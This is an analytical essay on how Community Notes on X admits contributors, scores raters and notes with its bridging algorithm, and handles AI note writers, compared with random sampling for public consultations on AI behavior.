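# Who gets to write, rate and count: contributor admission, rating impact and volunteer pools in Community Notes, compared with random sampling for consultations on AI behavior

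## How Community Notes selects notes, and the ways a panel can be recruited

Community Notes is a program on the social media platform X in which volunteers attach short explanatory notes to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and their ratings determine which ones the public sees. Twitter (now X) began it in January 2021 as a small pilot named Birdwatch and opened it to a general audience in late 2022. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built similar systems.

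Which notes appear depends on who takes part and on the algorithm that turns their ratings into a decision, not on choices by X's staff. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the team behind the program, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues say that they have no button for promoting or demoting a single note and have never changed a note's status. They say the company would step in only if a note broke platform rules. X publishes the algorithm's code, the notes and the ratings, so outsiders can check how notes are selected. Anyone consulting the public on how AI systems should behave must also decide whom to ask and whose answers to count.

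### From proposal to display

A contributor (a person enrolled in Community Notes) might see a post that presents two-year-old footage of a bombing as part of this week's war, and write a note giving the footage's real age, with a link. X must first let her join and later let her write. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements for joining: an account active for at least six months, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's policies. New contributors can only rate notes. They can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the notes' eventual outcomes.

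Her note starts with the status Needs More Ratings. Only contributors can see it at this stage, and each of them may rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. As ratings arrive, the scoring program recalculates the note's status. If the status becomes Helpful, the note appears under the post for everyone. If it becomes Not Helpful, the note is hidden even from contributors unless they take an extra step to open it. Without enough agreement either way, the status remains Needs More Ratings.

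Who rates a note depends largely on who happens to see it while browsing. The program's founding paper, *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), describes a separate page that listed notes short of ratings, but a large majority of ratings in the pilot came from people who saw the note during ordinary use of Twitter. Contributors who followed a post's author, or accounts likely to repost it, were much more likely than other contributors to rate a note on it. The raters of the bombing note are therefore a subset of the contributor pool, shaped by who follows whom and who cares enough to respond.

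The scorer then runs once, compares each rater's past ratings with the provisional results, and excludes ratings from people with poor records before running again. A displayed note therefore depends on four selections of people. Community Notes' rules determine who may join, who may write, and whose ratings count, while chance and inclination determine who rates.

The scorer keeps updating a note's status after X displays it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 437,396 notes from the public rollout in late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them (10.0%), and 30.2% of those later lost their Helpful status and disappeared from the post. The number of ratings rises sharply once a note is public, and the new raters differ as a group from those who approved it. Contributors whose rating history resembles the note writer's add support,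 while those with opposed histories add negative ratings. In the paper's counterfactual runs, the second group accounts for a substantial part of the disappearances.

Since September 2025, outside developers and X's own team have also been able to run AI programs that propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the team's own program produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had no human proposal. In February 2026 X added a hybrid, described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), in which the language model Grok drafts a note and contributors refine it through ratings and written suggestions. Only human contributors rate notes. As AI drafts more of them, people influence the outcome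 mainly through rating, so the makeup of the rating pool matters more than it did in 2021.

### The rating model

The pilot first used a supermajority rule, under which a note passed if 84% of its ratings were Helpful. A like-minded group could reach 84% on almost any note if few others rated it. The team replaced the rule with what is now called bridging, which selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other rate as helpful. The algorithm infers who usually disagrees from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics.

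The ratings enter as numbers. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the coding as 1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful and 0 for Not Helpful. (The model in the 2022 paper used only 0 and 1.) For each pair of rater and note, the model predicts the rating as a sum:

rating = global intercept + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global intercept measures how readily raters approve notes overall, and the rater intercept measures how lenient one person is. The rater and note factors are single positive or negative numbers that place the rater and the note on the main line of disagreement in the data. The model multiplies these factors, which raises the predicted approval if their signs match and lowers it if they differ. The note intercept is the part of a note's approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. A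 note becomes Helpful when its intercept reaches 0.40. The Not Helpful threshold was −0.08 in the 2022 paper and is −0.05 in the version that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe. They add that the live scorer has changed in its details but keeps the same core structure.

None of these numbers is known beforehand, so the program estimates them from the ratings by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large parameters. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. This fivefold difference makes the program favor viewpoint over merit when explaining a rating. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier intercept penalty because they feared showing bad notes more than missing good ones.

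Two invented notes show the effect. Each has ten ratings, all Helpful. All ten of Note A's raters have a factor of +1, while Note B has five raters at +1 and five at −1. To keep the arithmetic short, this example sets the global intercept to 0.2 and every rater intercept to zero, and counts the penalty once per rating. A Helpful rating is worth 1, so each note's intercept and factor must account for the remaining 0.8.

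For Note A, every rater's prediction is 0.2 plus the intercept plus the factor. Any intercept and factor that add up to 0.8 fit the ratings perfectly, so the penalty determines the split. The penalty is smallest when the factor is five times the intercept. For Note B, a positive factor would raise the prediction for five raters and lower it for the other five, so only the intercept can raise it for all ten.

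| Invented note | Ratings | Note factor | Note intercept | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 Helpful, all from raters at +1 | 0.65 | 0.13 | Needs More Ratings |
| B | 5 Helpful from raters at +1, 5 Helpful from raters at −1 | 0 | 0.70 | Helpful |

The figures add up to slightly less than 0.8 because the penalty pulls every parameter toward zero. Under the old 84% rule, both notes would have passed. If the five raters at −1 had instead marked Note B Not Helpful, its intercept would have fallen to 0.26 and its factor risen to 0.49, and the note would also have missed the threshold. The real program is more complicated because it estimates every rater's factor at the same time from all the ratings.

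Note A failed because no opponents rated it, not because opponents objected to it. A good note can stay hidden for that reason alone, and refining the formula cannot fix this, because the opinions of people who never rated the note are missing.

The 2022 paper compared bridging with the supermajority rule by showing Twitter users outside the program a misleading tweet, either alone or with a note. In the December 2021 wave, with 7,387 respondents, notes chosen by the bridging model made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, against 22% for notes chosen by the supermajority rule. Democrats found the model's picks about three percentage points more helpful than the baselines' picks, and Republicans about ten. That wave was also used to choose among the candidate algorithms, so part of the lead may be luck. In a later wave, which tested only the chosen model and included somewhat lower-scoring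 notes, the reduction was about 26%. The advantage over the supermajority rule looks real, but its size is less certain than the 41% figure suggests.

### How much gets through

By December 2, 2025, the public record held over 2.2 million notes and about 184 million ratings from roughly 1.3 million raters, according to Nudo and colleagues. That averages about 140 ratings per rater, but activity is very uneven. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the most active tenth of raters supply 61.5% of all ratings.

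Few notes reach the public. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian et al., 2026) covers the first four years, to January 2025, in which 227,702 people wrote 1,614,743 notes. Of these, 8.3% became Helpful, 87.7% stayed at Needs More Ratings, and about 4% were Not Helpful. Of the posts with at least one proposed note, 13.55% ever got a Helpful one. The average delay was 26 hours. Attracting many notes does not guarantee that a post gets a Helpful one. The most annotated post in the data, Donald Trump's mugshot from August 2023, drew 90 notes, and none had become Helpful when the paper was written.

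A note can be undecided because too few people rated it, or because it got enough ratings but still no verdict. Miller and colleagues found that a note effectively needs about ten ratings to become Helpful and about five to become Not Helpful. In June 2026, 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so they were undecided mostly for lack of raters. Among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or a decision, 10.4% were Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, so around four in five had enough ratings and still no verdict.

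Since AI writers arrived, the number of notes reaching Helpful per day has grown, rising 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. People did nearly all the drafting in the program's first four years, so the rates from that period should not be treated as current.

The makers of Community Notes do not regard its low publication rate as a fault. In the interview, Baxter and colleagues argue that many proposed notes are not accurate or well written, and that a correct note that half its readers find unfair may lower trust in the system overall. That is a reasonable argument for showing no note on a social media post, but it applies poorly to a consultation, where the organizer usually needs some answer on the contested questions too.

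### Four ways to recruit a panel

Under **open volunteering**, anyone eligible may take part, so the pool is self-selected. On Community Notes, people select themselves twice, by choosing whether to enroll and which notes to rate.

**Volunteering with a track-record test** starts from the same self-selected pool but gives influence only to people whose earlier contributions met a standard. Community Notes applies such a test before letting a person write notes, and again when selecting whose ratings to keep in scoring.

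For a **quota sample**, the organizer fills the panel, often from paid volunteers, until its shares of age, sex, region or other traits match chosen targets. Quotas control only the traits the organizer chooses, so the panel's other traits depend on who signs up. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), an experiment on social media comments, recruited about 5,000 Americans from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and balanced them by gender and political ideology. The sample was still more educated than the US adult population and had a smaller share of independents. Participants also needed at least 20 earlier Prolific submissions and a 95% approval rate, so they were screened on their track record as well.

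A **random sample** is a group drawn by chance, so that every member of a defined population has a known probability of being invited. The surveys behind the 2022 Birdwatch paper used a random sample of Twitter users, stratified by age, gender and activity, that excluded people already in the program. Chance determines only who is invited, and people can still decline. **Sortition** is random selection for a panel that will meet and deliberate. The organizer usually sends random invitations and then holds a second draw among those who accept, balanced so that the panel resembles the population.

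The choice among these ways of recruiting people for a consultation on how AI systems should behave depends largely on whether a track record can mean anything there. Community Notes can score people against the eventual status of each note, although other raters produce that status. A question such as how blunt a chatbot should be with a frightened patient has no comparable status to score people against, unless the organizer constructs one from the participants' own answers.

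## Joining Community Notes and earning the right to write

### Eligibility and the weekly draw

The conditions for joining (account age, a verified phone number and a clean recent record) have changed little since the pilot. They mainly keep out fake accounts, and none of them concerns what a person knows or thinks. Birdwatch's *Signing up*, a page from the pilot's guide, required a number from a trusted US carrier that no other Birdwatch account was using, to make it more likely that contributors were real people and not bots. X dropped the US-carrier condition as it opened the program to other countries in 2023 and 2024.

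Meeting the eligibility requirements only lets a person apply. A representative of X told Canada's parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the company takes in applicants "every week in a fair and randomized process", after which they can start rating. The representative said the network had 800,000 contributors, more than 30,000 of them in Canada, but gave no further detail about the selection process. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 study by the US think tank R Street Institute, used more recent enrollment records covering 1,407,713 participants.

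"Randomized" here means a lottery among applicants, not a random sample of X's users. Suppose 10,000 users are eligible, and half of them follow politics closely. If 3% of the politically engaged half apply and 1% of the other half do, X receives 150 applications from the first group and 50 from the second. It then draws 40 names by lot from these 200 applicants, so the 9,800 people who didn't apply have no chance of being picked. On average, 30 of the 40 will be politically engaged and 10 will not, even though the eligible users were split evenly. Drawing more names would only bring the result closer to the three-to-one ratio among applicants.

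Meta (2025), which admits contributors to its own version of Community Notes in the same way, gave another reason for the lottery in a request to the Oversight Board, the body that reviews its content decisions. Admitting people gradually and at random makes it harder for an organized group to enter together and push particular notes up or down. If 200 supporters of a politician sign up on the day a damaging note appears, only a few of them get in while the note's status is still open. This mostly just delays a patient group, though, since all its members get in if the waitlist eventually clears.

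### Rating impact

In 2022, Twitter began requiring newcomers to rate notes before they could write them. Each person started with a score of zero, called rating impact, and could write once it reached five. Mohammadi and colleagues, citing X's documentation from 2025, report the same threshold.

The score rises when a contributor's rating agrees with the status a note later reaches, and falls when it disagrees. For example, a newcomer might mark the previous section's note about two-year-old bombing footage Helpful while its status is still Needs More Ratings. Her score goes up if the note becomes Helpful and down if it becomes Not Helpful. If the note never reaches either status, her score doesn't change and she is no closer to being able to write notes.

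In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Twitter specified that the score increases when a contributor rates a note before it has reached a status. Without this restriction, a newcomer could qualify quickly by looking up old notes and copying the settled verdicts. *Contributor helpfulness scores*, an older page of Community Notes' documentation, gives this reason for a similar restriction on a separate measure, the rater helpfulness score, and adds that the restriction rewards people for rating quickly. A late rating still counts toward the note's status but earns the rater no credit.

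So the newcomer has to predict a note's eventual status, and X has no set of correct answers to grade her against. A person who spots a subtle error in a popular note and rates it Not Helpful loses Rating Impact if the note later becomes Helpful.

The test also measures skill at rating, which is different from the skill needed to write notes. Raters judge a finished note, while writers have to notice that a post is misleading, find a source and explain the problem in a couple of sentences that opponents will accept. The two skills are probably related, since someone who recognizes which notes win broad approval has some idea of how to write one. But a good researcher with unusual ratings would wait longer for access than a mediocre writer with a good sense of what other contributors like.

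### How many ratings it takes to reach five

X has been clearer about which ratings raise or lower the score than about how much they change it. The arithmetic here assumes that each of these ratings raises or lowers it by one point.

In the program's first four years, 12.3% of notes reached a verdict (8.3% Helpful and about 4% Not Helpful). Suppose a newcomer rates notes that are typical in this respect, always before the verdict, and matches 80% of the verdicts that arrive. Each rating then has a 12.3% chance of counting at all. When it counts, it adds a point 80% of the time and removes one 20% of the time, for an average gain of 0.6 points. The expected gain per rating is:

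0.123 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.074

A newcomer would need about 68 ratings on average (5 / 0.074). Only about eight of these would ever produce a verdict, with six or seven matches and one or two misses. The decision to let someone write therefore rests on very little evidence, and luck plays a large part. If the score can fall below zero, the standard deviation is about 38 ratings, so equally able newcomers could easily need 30 or 110.

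The same method works for people with worse judgment, or with none:

| Invented newcomer | Share of verdicts matched | Expected gain per rating | Average ratings to reach 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge | 80% | 0.074 | 68 |
| Weaker judge | 60% | 0.025 | 203 |
| Marks every note Helpful | 67% | 0.043 | 116 |

The third newcomer marks every note Helpful without reading it. Because about two-thirds of the verdicts in this period were Helpful, he matches them more often than an honest rater who gets 60% right. If the real scoring resembles this simple version, the threshold of five slows down careless people without excluding them. It works better against someone who contradicts the verdicts more often than not, because his score tends to fall as he rates more notes.

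Real newcomers probably need fewer ratings than the table implies, because the notes they rate are more likely than most to reach a verdict. Many notes stay undecided because too few people rate them, and few newcomers come across those. The program also picks out promising notes in a tab called Needs Your Help, to get them enough ratings for a verdict. It favors proposed notes on recent posts that X expects to spread widely, and takes the writer's record into account. If 30% of the notes a careful newcomer finds there reach a verdict, the average number of ratings needed falls from 68 to about 28. Late ratings push the number back up, because popular notes get their verdicts sooner and a rating that arrives afterward earns nothing.

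### Writing impact, the lock and top writers

Once a contributor starts writing notes, she gets a second score, writing impact, which rises when one of her notes becomes Helpful and falls when one becomes Not Helpful.

Twitter warned in 2022 that contributors could temporarily lose the ability to write notes if their notes repeatedly ended up with Not Helpful status. It gave no number in the announcement, but the usually reported threshold is three Not Helpful notes among a contributor's last five.

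How strict that is depends on which notes count toward the five. In the R Street Institute data, which run from September 2025 to March 2026, 31.5% of human-written notes that reached a verdict were Not Helpful. If only notes with a verdict count, about 18% of runs of five at that average rate would contain three or more Not Helpful notes, and many ordinary writers would be locked out at some point. If undecided notes also count, the figure falls below 0.1%, because only 4.1% of all human-written notes became Not Helpful. The lock would then affect almost nobody except people who write bad notes that attract many raters.

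The lock applies only to writing. A locked contributor can still rate notes, which is how she first earned the right to write and is now her only way to improve her record. Starting again under a new name would take longer, because she would need another phone number and an account at least six months old, and would then have to be picked in the weekly draw and earn five points from zero. The eligibility conditions therefore make it harder to escape a bad record, as well as filtering out bots.

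Successful writers gain some influence over what the program covers, and advantages that can help them succeed again, apart from any difference in skill. Any user of X can request a note on a post, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe how X alerts top writers, those with high writing impact, when a post has collected enough requests. Top writers therefore learn early where there is demand. Their notes are also more likely to appear in the Needs Your Help tab, where positive writing impact is among the criteria, and a note that more people rate is more likely to get a verdict.

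Having their first note published also made contributors slightly more likely (5%) to write another, the news site Indicator found. It compared contributors whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold for display with those whose first note fell just short. The notes were about equally good, but X showed only the first group's to the public.

### When the rule took effect, and whether notes improved

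Twitter applied the rating test to new contributors from September 2022 and extended it to everyone on December 21, 2022, including people who had been writing notes since the pilot. According to the announcement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, contributors who had joined before September kept their access if they already had a rating impact of at least five or a writing impact of at least one. Newcomers could not qualify through writing impact.

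The company justified the extension by claiming that the September rule had "increased average note quality so much" that everyone should meet it. It gave no figures and did not define quality, which could mean the share of notes that became Helpful, the share that became Not Helpful, or the judgment of outside reviewers.

The claim is plausible. Requiring people to read and rate dozens of notes before writing one should discourage trolls, and probably teaches everyone else what a successful note looks like. But comparing notes from before and after September 2022 would be weak evidence, even with numbers, because the announcement that introduced the test also said Twitter planned to admit larger groups of applicants more often and show notes to more people in the US. Both changes could affect who wrote notes, what they wrote about and how many ratings the notes received. The survey results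 in the announcement concern how displayed notes affected readers, so they don't show whether the test improved the supply of notes.

Average quality could also rise even as the test kept out some good notes. If it stopped nine bad notes and one good one, the average would improve, but one misleading post would go uncorrected. Ordinary program data do not show which notes the test prevented, because ineligible newcomers write nothing. Twitter could have measured both effects by letting a randomly chosen group of newcomers write immediately and comparing the number of good and bad notes they wrote with the number from other newcomers.

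### Admission at Meta and TikTok

Meta built its program on X's published algorithm but left out the rating test for writers, so its users can write as soon as they come off the waitlist.

| | X | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Account | At least six months old, no recent violations | More than six months old, no severe or repeated violations, owner over 18 |
| Identity check | Verified phone number | Verified phone number or two-factor authentication |
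| Admission | Random weekly draw from applicants | Gradual random draw from a waitlist |
| Right to write | At a rating impact of five | Immediately |
| Automated writers | Admitted through a separate test | Not admitted |

Under Meta's *Community Notes*, the program's public rules as of September 2026, a person's ratings start to count only after she has submitted ten. The algorithm can use those ten ratings to infer whom she usually agrees with, and they don't have to be right. Meta also lets Facebook Pages enroll, so a contributor can be an organization's account.

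Meta's results do not show whether X's test is worth having. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* reports that in September 2025 Meta had over 70,000 contributors and more than 15,000 notes, of which it had published 6%. X published 8.3% of its notes over its first four years. X's share would be higher if the test improves notes, but Meta's program was only months old, covered one country and had far fewer raters per platform user. A shortage of raters would produce the same gap even if the notes were equally good. That month Meta began testing a version in which anyone could rate notes, which suggests that it saw the supply of ratings as a problem.

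The Oversight Board's *Community Notes Policy Advisory Opinion* accepts that account age, phone checks and random admission are meant to stop coordinated groups, but finds it unclear whether they are strong enough. AI agents make it easier to create and run many accounts, which can each apply after six months. Meta told the board that it had so far found no coordinated gaming of the program. The board still recommended that Meta leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks until data show that the safeguards work.

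The opinion also raises a problem that a lottery among applicants cannot fix. If a minority has poor internet access, few of its members will become contributors, and the algorithm may have no data on the disagreement that matters most to them. Two larger groups who share a prejudice against that minority could then provide the "agreement across divides" needed to publish a harmful note. Since the opinion, Meta has begun tests in 16 Latin American countries, where people can sign up as contributors but notes are not yet public.

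TikTok's counterpart, Footnotes, opened in the United States in 2025. Contributors had to be adults with at least six months on the app and no recent violations, which were much like Meta's conditions.

### Automated writers

Automated writers cannot qualify through X's rating test because they are not allowed to rate notes. A developer who wants to run one needs access to X's programming interface and, according to X's developer documentation, must enroll the account as an AI Note Writer. The account then has to earn admission with the notes it writes. Miller and colleagues describe automatic checks on an account's recent notes, including whether the links are valid and whether a classifier detects harassment. After admission, the number of notes the account may submit depends on its hit rate, meaning how often its earlier notes succeeded. The admission test for programs measures the ability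 to write a good note more directly than the test for human contributors, who earn the right to write by rating other people's notes.

R Street Institute found 27 enrolled AI accounts in the data for September 2025 to March 2026, and 24 of them wrote at least one note. Those 24 wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of their notes, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes, so AI accounts wrote 13.9% of all the notes that became Helpful. Their output grew from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February.

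Part of the difference comes from how many notes got enough ratings for a decision, but AI notes still lead when undecided notes are left out. Among notes that got a decision, 88.8% of AI notes were rated Helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. When raters marked an AI note Not Helpful, the most common reason was that the post did not need a note. Some programs had corrected the facts in obvious jokes.

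Two of the 24 accounts did worse than the human average. One had written 101 notes, and 31.6% of those with a verdict were Helpful. The other had written 217, and 46.2% of those with a verdict were Helpful. Checks for working links and harassment may not catch a program that writes polite, well-sourced notes nobody needs. The quota is a better safeguard because it depends on what human raters decide.

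The high success rate of AI notes also makes the human test easier to pass without any judgment. Under the earlier one-point assumption, a newcomer who marked every AI-written note Helpful would gain a point on 18.0% of them and lose one on 2.3%. She would reach five points after about 32 ratings, less than half as many as the careful judge in the earlier table needed. X could correct for this by giving more credit for less predictable verdicts, such as Not Helpful on notes from writers with good records.

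Writing has become concentrated in very few accounts. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X, replied that people clearly value notes from AI writers. The ratings support his claim, since each of those notes had to pass the same bridging test as any other. But the eight accounts also chose which posts to check and in which languages, and raters can't approve a note that nobody proposed.

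It took longer to establish who ran the accounts. R Street Institute described the operators as unknown, and Indicator wrote in its May analysis that power was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. By October, DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that the six AI writers then dominating the program belonged to X. This fits the large share of Helpful notes that Miller and colleagues attributed to the X team's program in June.

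This required no cheating, because the entry test assessed only the notes, which were good, and not whether the six accounts had six owners or one. That may be acceptable for a correction under a post, because a reader can follow the link and check the claim. But an organizer who used the same kind of test to recruit people for a consultation on AI behavior could receive excellent submissions that nearly all came from one company, and the quality scores would not show this.

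## How a rater's record decides whether their ratings count

Community Notes uses a contributor's rater helpfulness score to decide whether their ratings count. This score is the share of their eligible ratings that matched the notes' final status, minus penalties. Rating impact, the running score that lets a contributor write notes once it reaches five points, doesn't affect whether their ratings count. Both scores reward agreement with a note's final status, but rating impact is a total and the helpfulness score is a proportion, so a person can do well on one and badly on the other.

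Suppose a contributor has made 100 eligible ratings and 62 of them matched. If each match adds a point of rating impact and each miss removes one, she has 24 points and can write notes. But her helpfulness score is 0.62, below the pass mark of 0.66, so the main scoring model discards her ratings. A newcomer who has made ten ratings, only one of them eligible, can't write notes, but his ratings count if that one matched.

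### Two rounds of scoring

Community Notes sets two minimums. A note needs five ratings before it can get a status, and a person needs ten ratings on notes with at least five ratings each before her ratings can count. Those ten ratings provide some basis for estimating whom she tends to agree with. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) explains why counting newcomers' ratings is risky. The penalty on large parameters pulls a new person's rater factor toward zero, so the model treats her as neutral until her ratings show otherwise, and it counts a neutral person's approval as evidence of quality.

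The main model then works in four steps:

1. It fits the rating equation to everyone's ratings and gives each note a provisional status.
2. It compares each contributor's record with those statuses, both as a rater and as a writer.
3. It drops all the ratings of anyone who fails, including the ratings that were right.
4. It fits the equation again to the ratings that remain, and this second fit supplies the note intercepts that determine status.

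*Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, calls the filter between the two fits the weirdest part of the algorithm. Pollsters, by comparison, don't discard respondents for predicting the poll's result badly. An excluded rater whose record improves can have her ratings counted again, because, according to X's *note ranking code*, a page of its documentation, the company reruns the scoring programs on the latest data as often as possible.

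X describes the scores as a way to give "more weight" to people with good records, which sounds like a sliding scale. The code that Community Notes publishes applies a plain pass or fail. A contributor at 0.67 counts as much as one at 0.99, and one at 0.65 doesn't count at all. Nor does the rating equation add a sliding scale of its own. As Goyal and colleagues show, once the model has subtracted leniency and viewpoint, it estimates a note's quality by averaging what is left, with equal weight for every rater. (They propose graded weights instead.)

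Together, the five-rating, ten-rating and helpfulness filters can remove most of the raters. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, ran the open-source scorer on English-language notes from the pilot. Between July 2021 and February 2022, 2,196 of 6,155 raters passed these filters (36%). Between March and September 2022, the number of raters doubled to 12,813, but the number who passed stayed about the same, at 2,171 (17%). The ten-rating minimum probably accounts for much of the loss, because many newcomers would have rated only a handful of notes. The program is now about a hundred times larger, so the current share could be quite different.

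Some of X's scoring skips the helpfulness filter. The company runs several versions of the model on different parts of the data, including models for particular topics. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the public documentation, explains that the topic models work best without the filter because it removes too many ratings for them to make confident predictions. A rater whom the filter excludes from the main model can therefore still influence a note through a topic model.

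### What makes a rating valid

Only what X calls valid ratings enter the helpfulness score. Community Notes requires all of the following:

- The contributor rated the note within 48 hours of its creation.
- The note ended up Helpful or Not Helpful.
- She rated it before it first reached either status.

As an exception, when a note flips between Helpful and Not Helpful, ratings made before the latest flip are valid if they also met the 48-hour limit.

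Suppose the note about two-year-old bombing footage is posted at nine on Monday morning and becomes Helpful at three that afternoon. A contributor who marks it Helpful at noon has made a valid rating that matches the verdict. Another who marks it Helpful at five gets no credit, because they could have copied the verdict. If the note flips to Not Helpful on Tuesday morning, both ratings count as valid, but neither matches the new verdict.

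The 48-hour limit stops people from building a good record by rating only notes whose outcome they can already predict. X publishes all rating data after 48 hours, and anyone could then use the data and the open-source code to work out where an undecided note was heading.

Valid ratings accumulate slowly. In the first four years, 12.3% of notes received a verdict, so a person who always rated typical notes in time would have needed about 244 ratings to collect 30 valid ones. Most raters have made fewer than that in total.

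### The pass mark

The score is:

rater helpfulness score = (s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of valid ratings a person has made, and s is the number that matched the final status. h is the number of notes they rated Helpful that other contributors broadly agreed were harassing or abusive. For most people h is zero, so the score is the share of valid ratings that matched.

A rater with 30 valid ratings and no penalty needs at least 20 matches, which give a score of 0.67, for their ratings to count. With 19 matches, the score is 0.63, and the final fit excludes all of their ratings.

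The 0.66 figure comes from X's 2024 documentation. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the code X published in June 2025 and describe the requirement as two thirds. Bertani and colleagues cite X's guide as of May 2026 for the five-rating and ten-rating minimums and the helpfulness filter. The basic rules are therefore current, though X may have adjusted the decimal thresholds.

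The ten-rating minimum covers all ratings, but only one has to be valid, so X judges some people on a single note. The table shows how often the previous section's three invented newcomers would pass with records of different lengths. The percentages in the headings are the shares of verdicts the newcomers match on average.

| Valid ratings | Matches needed | Careful judge (80%) passes | Weaker judge (60%) passes | Marks every note Helpful (67.5%) passes |
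|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 60% | 68% |
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 65% | 75% |
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 38% | 58% |
| 30 | 20 | 97% | 29% | 62% |
| 100 | 66 | Over 99% | 13% | 67% |

The filter separates the first two raters well when their records are long, but its results are close to random when they are short. A careful judge with only one valid rating has a one-in-five chance of getting it wrong and losing all her ratings. The third rater is more worrying because his average is slightly above the pass mark. The filter lets him through more often than not, while it removes most people who read the notes and get 60% right. The high success rate of AI-written notes makes his habit safer here too. A pass mark that moved with the share of Helpful verdicts would stop him, but the current one is fixed, so stopping him depends on the harassment penalty.

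### The harassment penalty

After the first fit, the program fits a similar model to find notes that even contributors who usually disagree consider harassing or abusive. Anyone who rated such a note Helpful loses ten matches from her score, even if her rating came too late to be valid.

One penalty lowers the score of a rater with 21 matches out of 30 from 0.70 to 0.37. Even a rater who had matched every verdict would need 30 valid ratings for their ratings to still count after one penalty, since (30 − 10) / 30 is 0.67. At an 80% match rate they would need about 72, and at 70% about 250. A single careless rating therefore disqualifies nearly any newcomer but may have little effect on someone with hundreds of valid ratings.

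In the published Community Notes code, the penalty starts at ten matches for approving a note with a harassment score of 2 and grows in proportion to the score, so approving a note that scores 3 subtracts fifteen matches. This is the most likely way for the man who marks everything Helpful to get caught. How soon that happens depends on how often he sees an abusive note, and X's other filters presumably keep those rare.

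### Losing ratings because of notes

Contributors who write notes must pass two further tests, and if they fail either one, their ratings do not count. Community Notes applies these tests to notes with at least five ratings and exempts contributors who have written no such notes.

For the first test, the program takes the share of a person's notes that became Helpful and subtracts five times the share that became Not Helpful. The result must be at least zero. Suppose she has written 20 notes, of which 3 became Helpful, 1 became Not Helpful and 16 are undecided:

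3/20 − 5 × 1/20 = 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10

She fails, so her ratings drop out of the second fit even if she has matched 90% of verdicts as a rater. Two more Helpful notes among the 20 would have brought her score to exactly zero, which is enough to pass. Deleting the bad note would not have helped, because notes deleted since May 2022 still count.

The second test requires an average note intercept of at least 0.05 across all of a writer's notes. A writer can fail it without ever getting a Not Helpful verdict if her notes rarely come near a Helpful one. On the first test alone, a writer with 20 undecided notes passes with a score of zero, which is higher than the score of the woman with three successes and one failure.

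The five-to-one ratio is demanding because human-written notes become Helpful only about twice as often as Not Helpful. A prolific writer with average results would fail. Still, X says the test removes only a small percentage of raters, which is plausible because most raters have never written a note and many writers have never received a Not Helpful verdict.

X seems to think that people who write notes that nobody with opposing views accepts are also poor judges of other people's notes. That may be true on average, but the helpfulness score already measures judgment directly, so the writing tests mostly matter for people who rate well and write badly. The tests also make writing risky for anyone who values their influence as a rater, because one unpopular note can lose them influence they would have kept by not writing.

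### Graded weights and coordinated ratings

The scorer does use graded weights in one side model, which handles complaints about a note's sources and accuracy. It gives each rater a reputation value, and complaints from raters with higher values affect the result more.

Community Notes has a separate rule for the complaint "Incorrect" that depends on who makes it. It estimates how likely each rater was to call a given note incorrect, using the positions of the rater and the note among other things. If the complaint is surprisingly common among people who were unlikely to make it, the note must clear a higher threshold, and a strong enough signal blocks it from Helpful status. This seems a sensible use of a rater's history, because an objection is more informative from someone who was likely to approve of the note than from someone who habitually objects, and the rule doesn't require raters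 to have agreed with past verdicts.

Checking raters' records does not protect the program against coordinated groups, because a group can earn good records on uncontroversial notes and then act together on the note it cares about. In May 2025, X extended its defenses so that when the scorer detects anomalous correlations between ratings, those ratings cannot help a note become Helpful. BetaNews' *X uses 'robustness update' to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) traces the change to a part of X's guide called "post selection similarity", which suggests that the check looks for people who keep choosing the same posts. X stressed that the check uses only public data and has public effects, unlike a hidden ban. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) also lists clique detection among X's safeguards, along with a waiting period in which provisionally Helpful notes collect more ratings.

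Social Media Today took the update to mean that the scorer treats coordinated ratings, for or against a note, as if they came from one user. X's own statement mentions only ratings that help a note reach Helpful status. But organized groups also try to get notes hidden. The Tow Center's *As tech companies further embrace community notes*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, describes efforts on the messaging app Telegram to push notes that were already Helpful back to Needs More Ratings, where the public can't see them. A check that discounts only suspicious approval would not affect such a campaign.

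### How the pool and the verdicts shape each other

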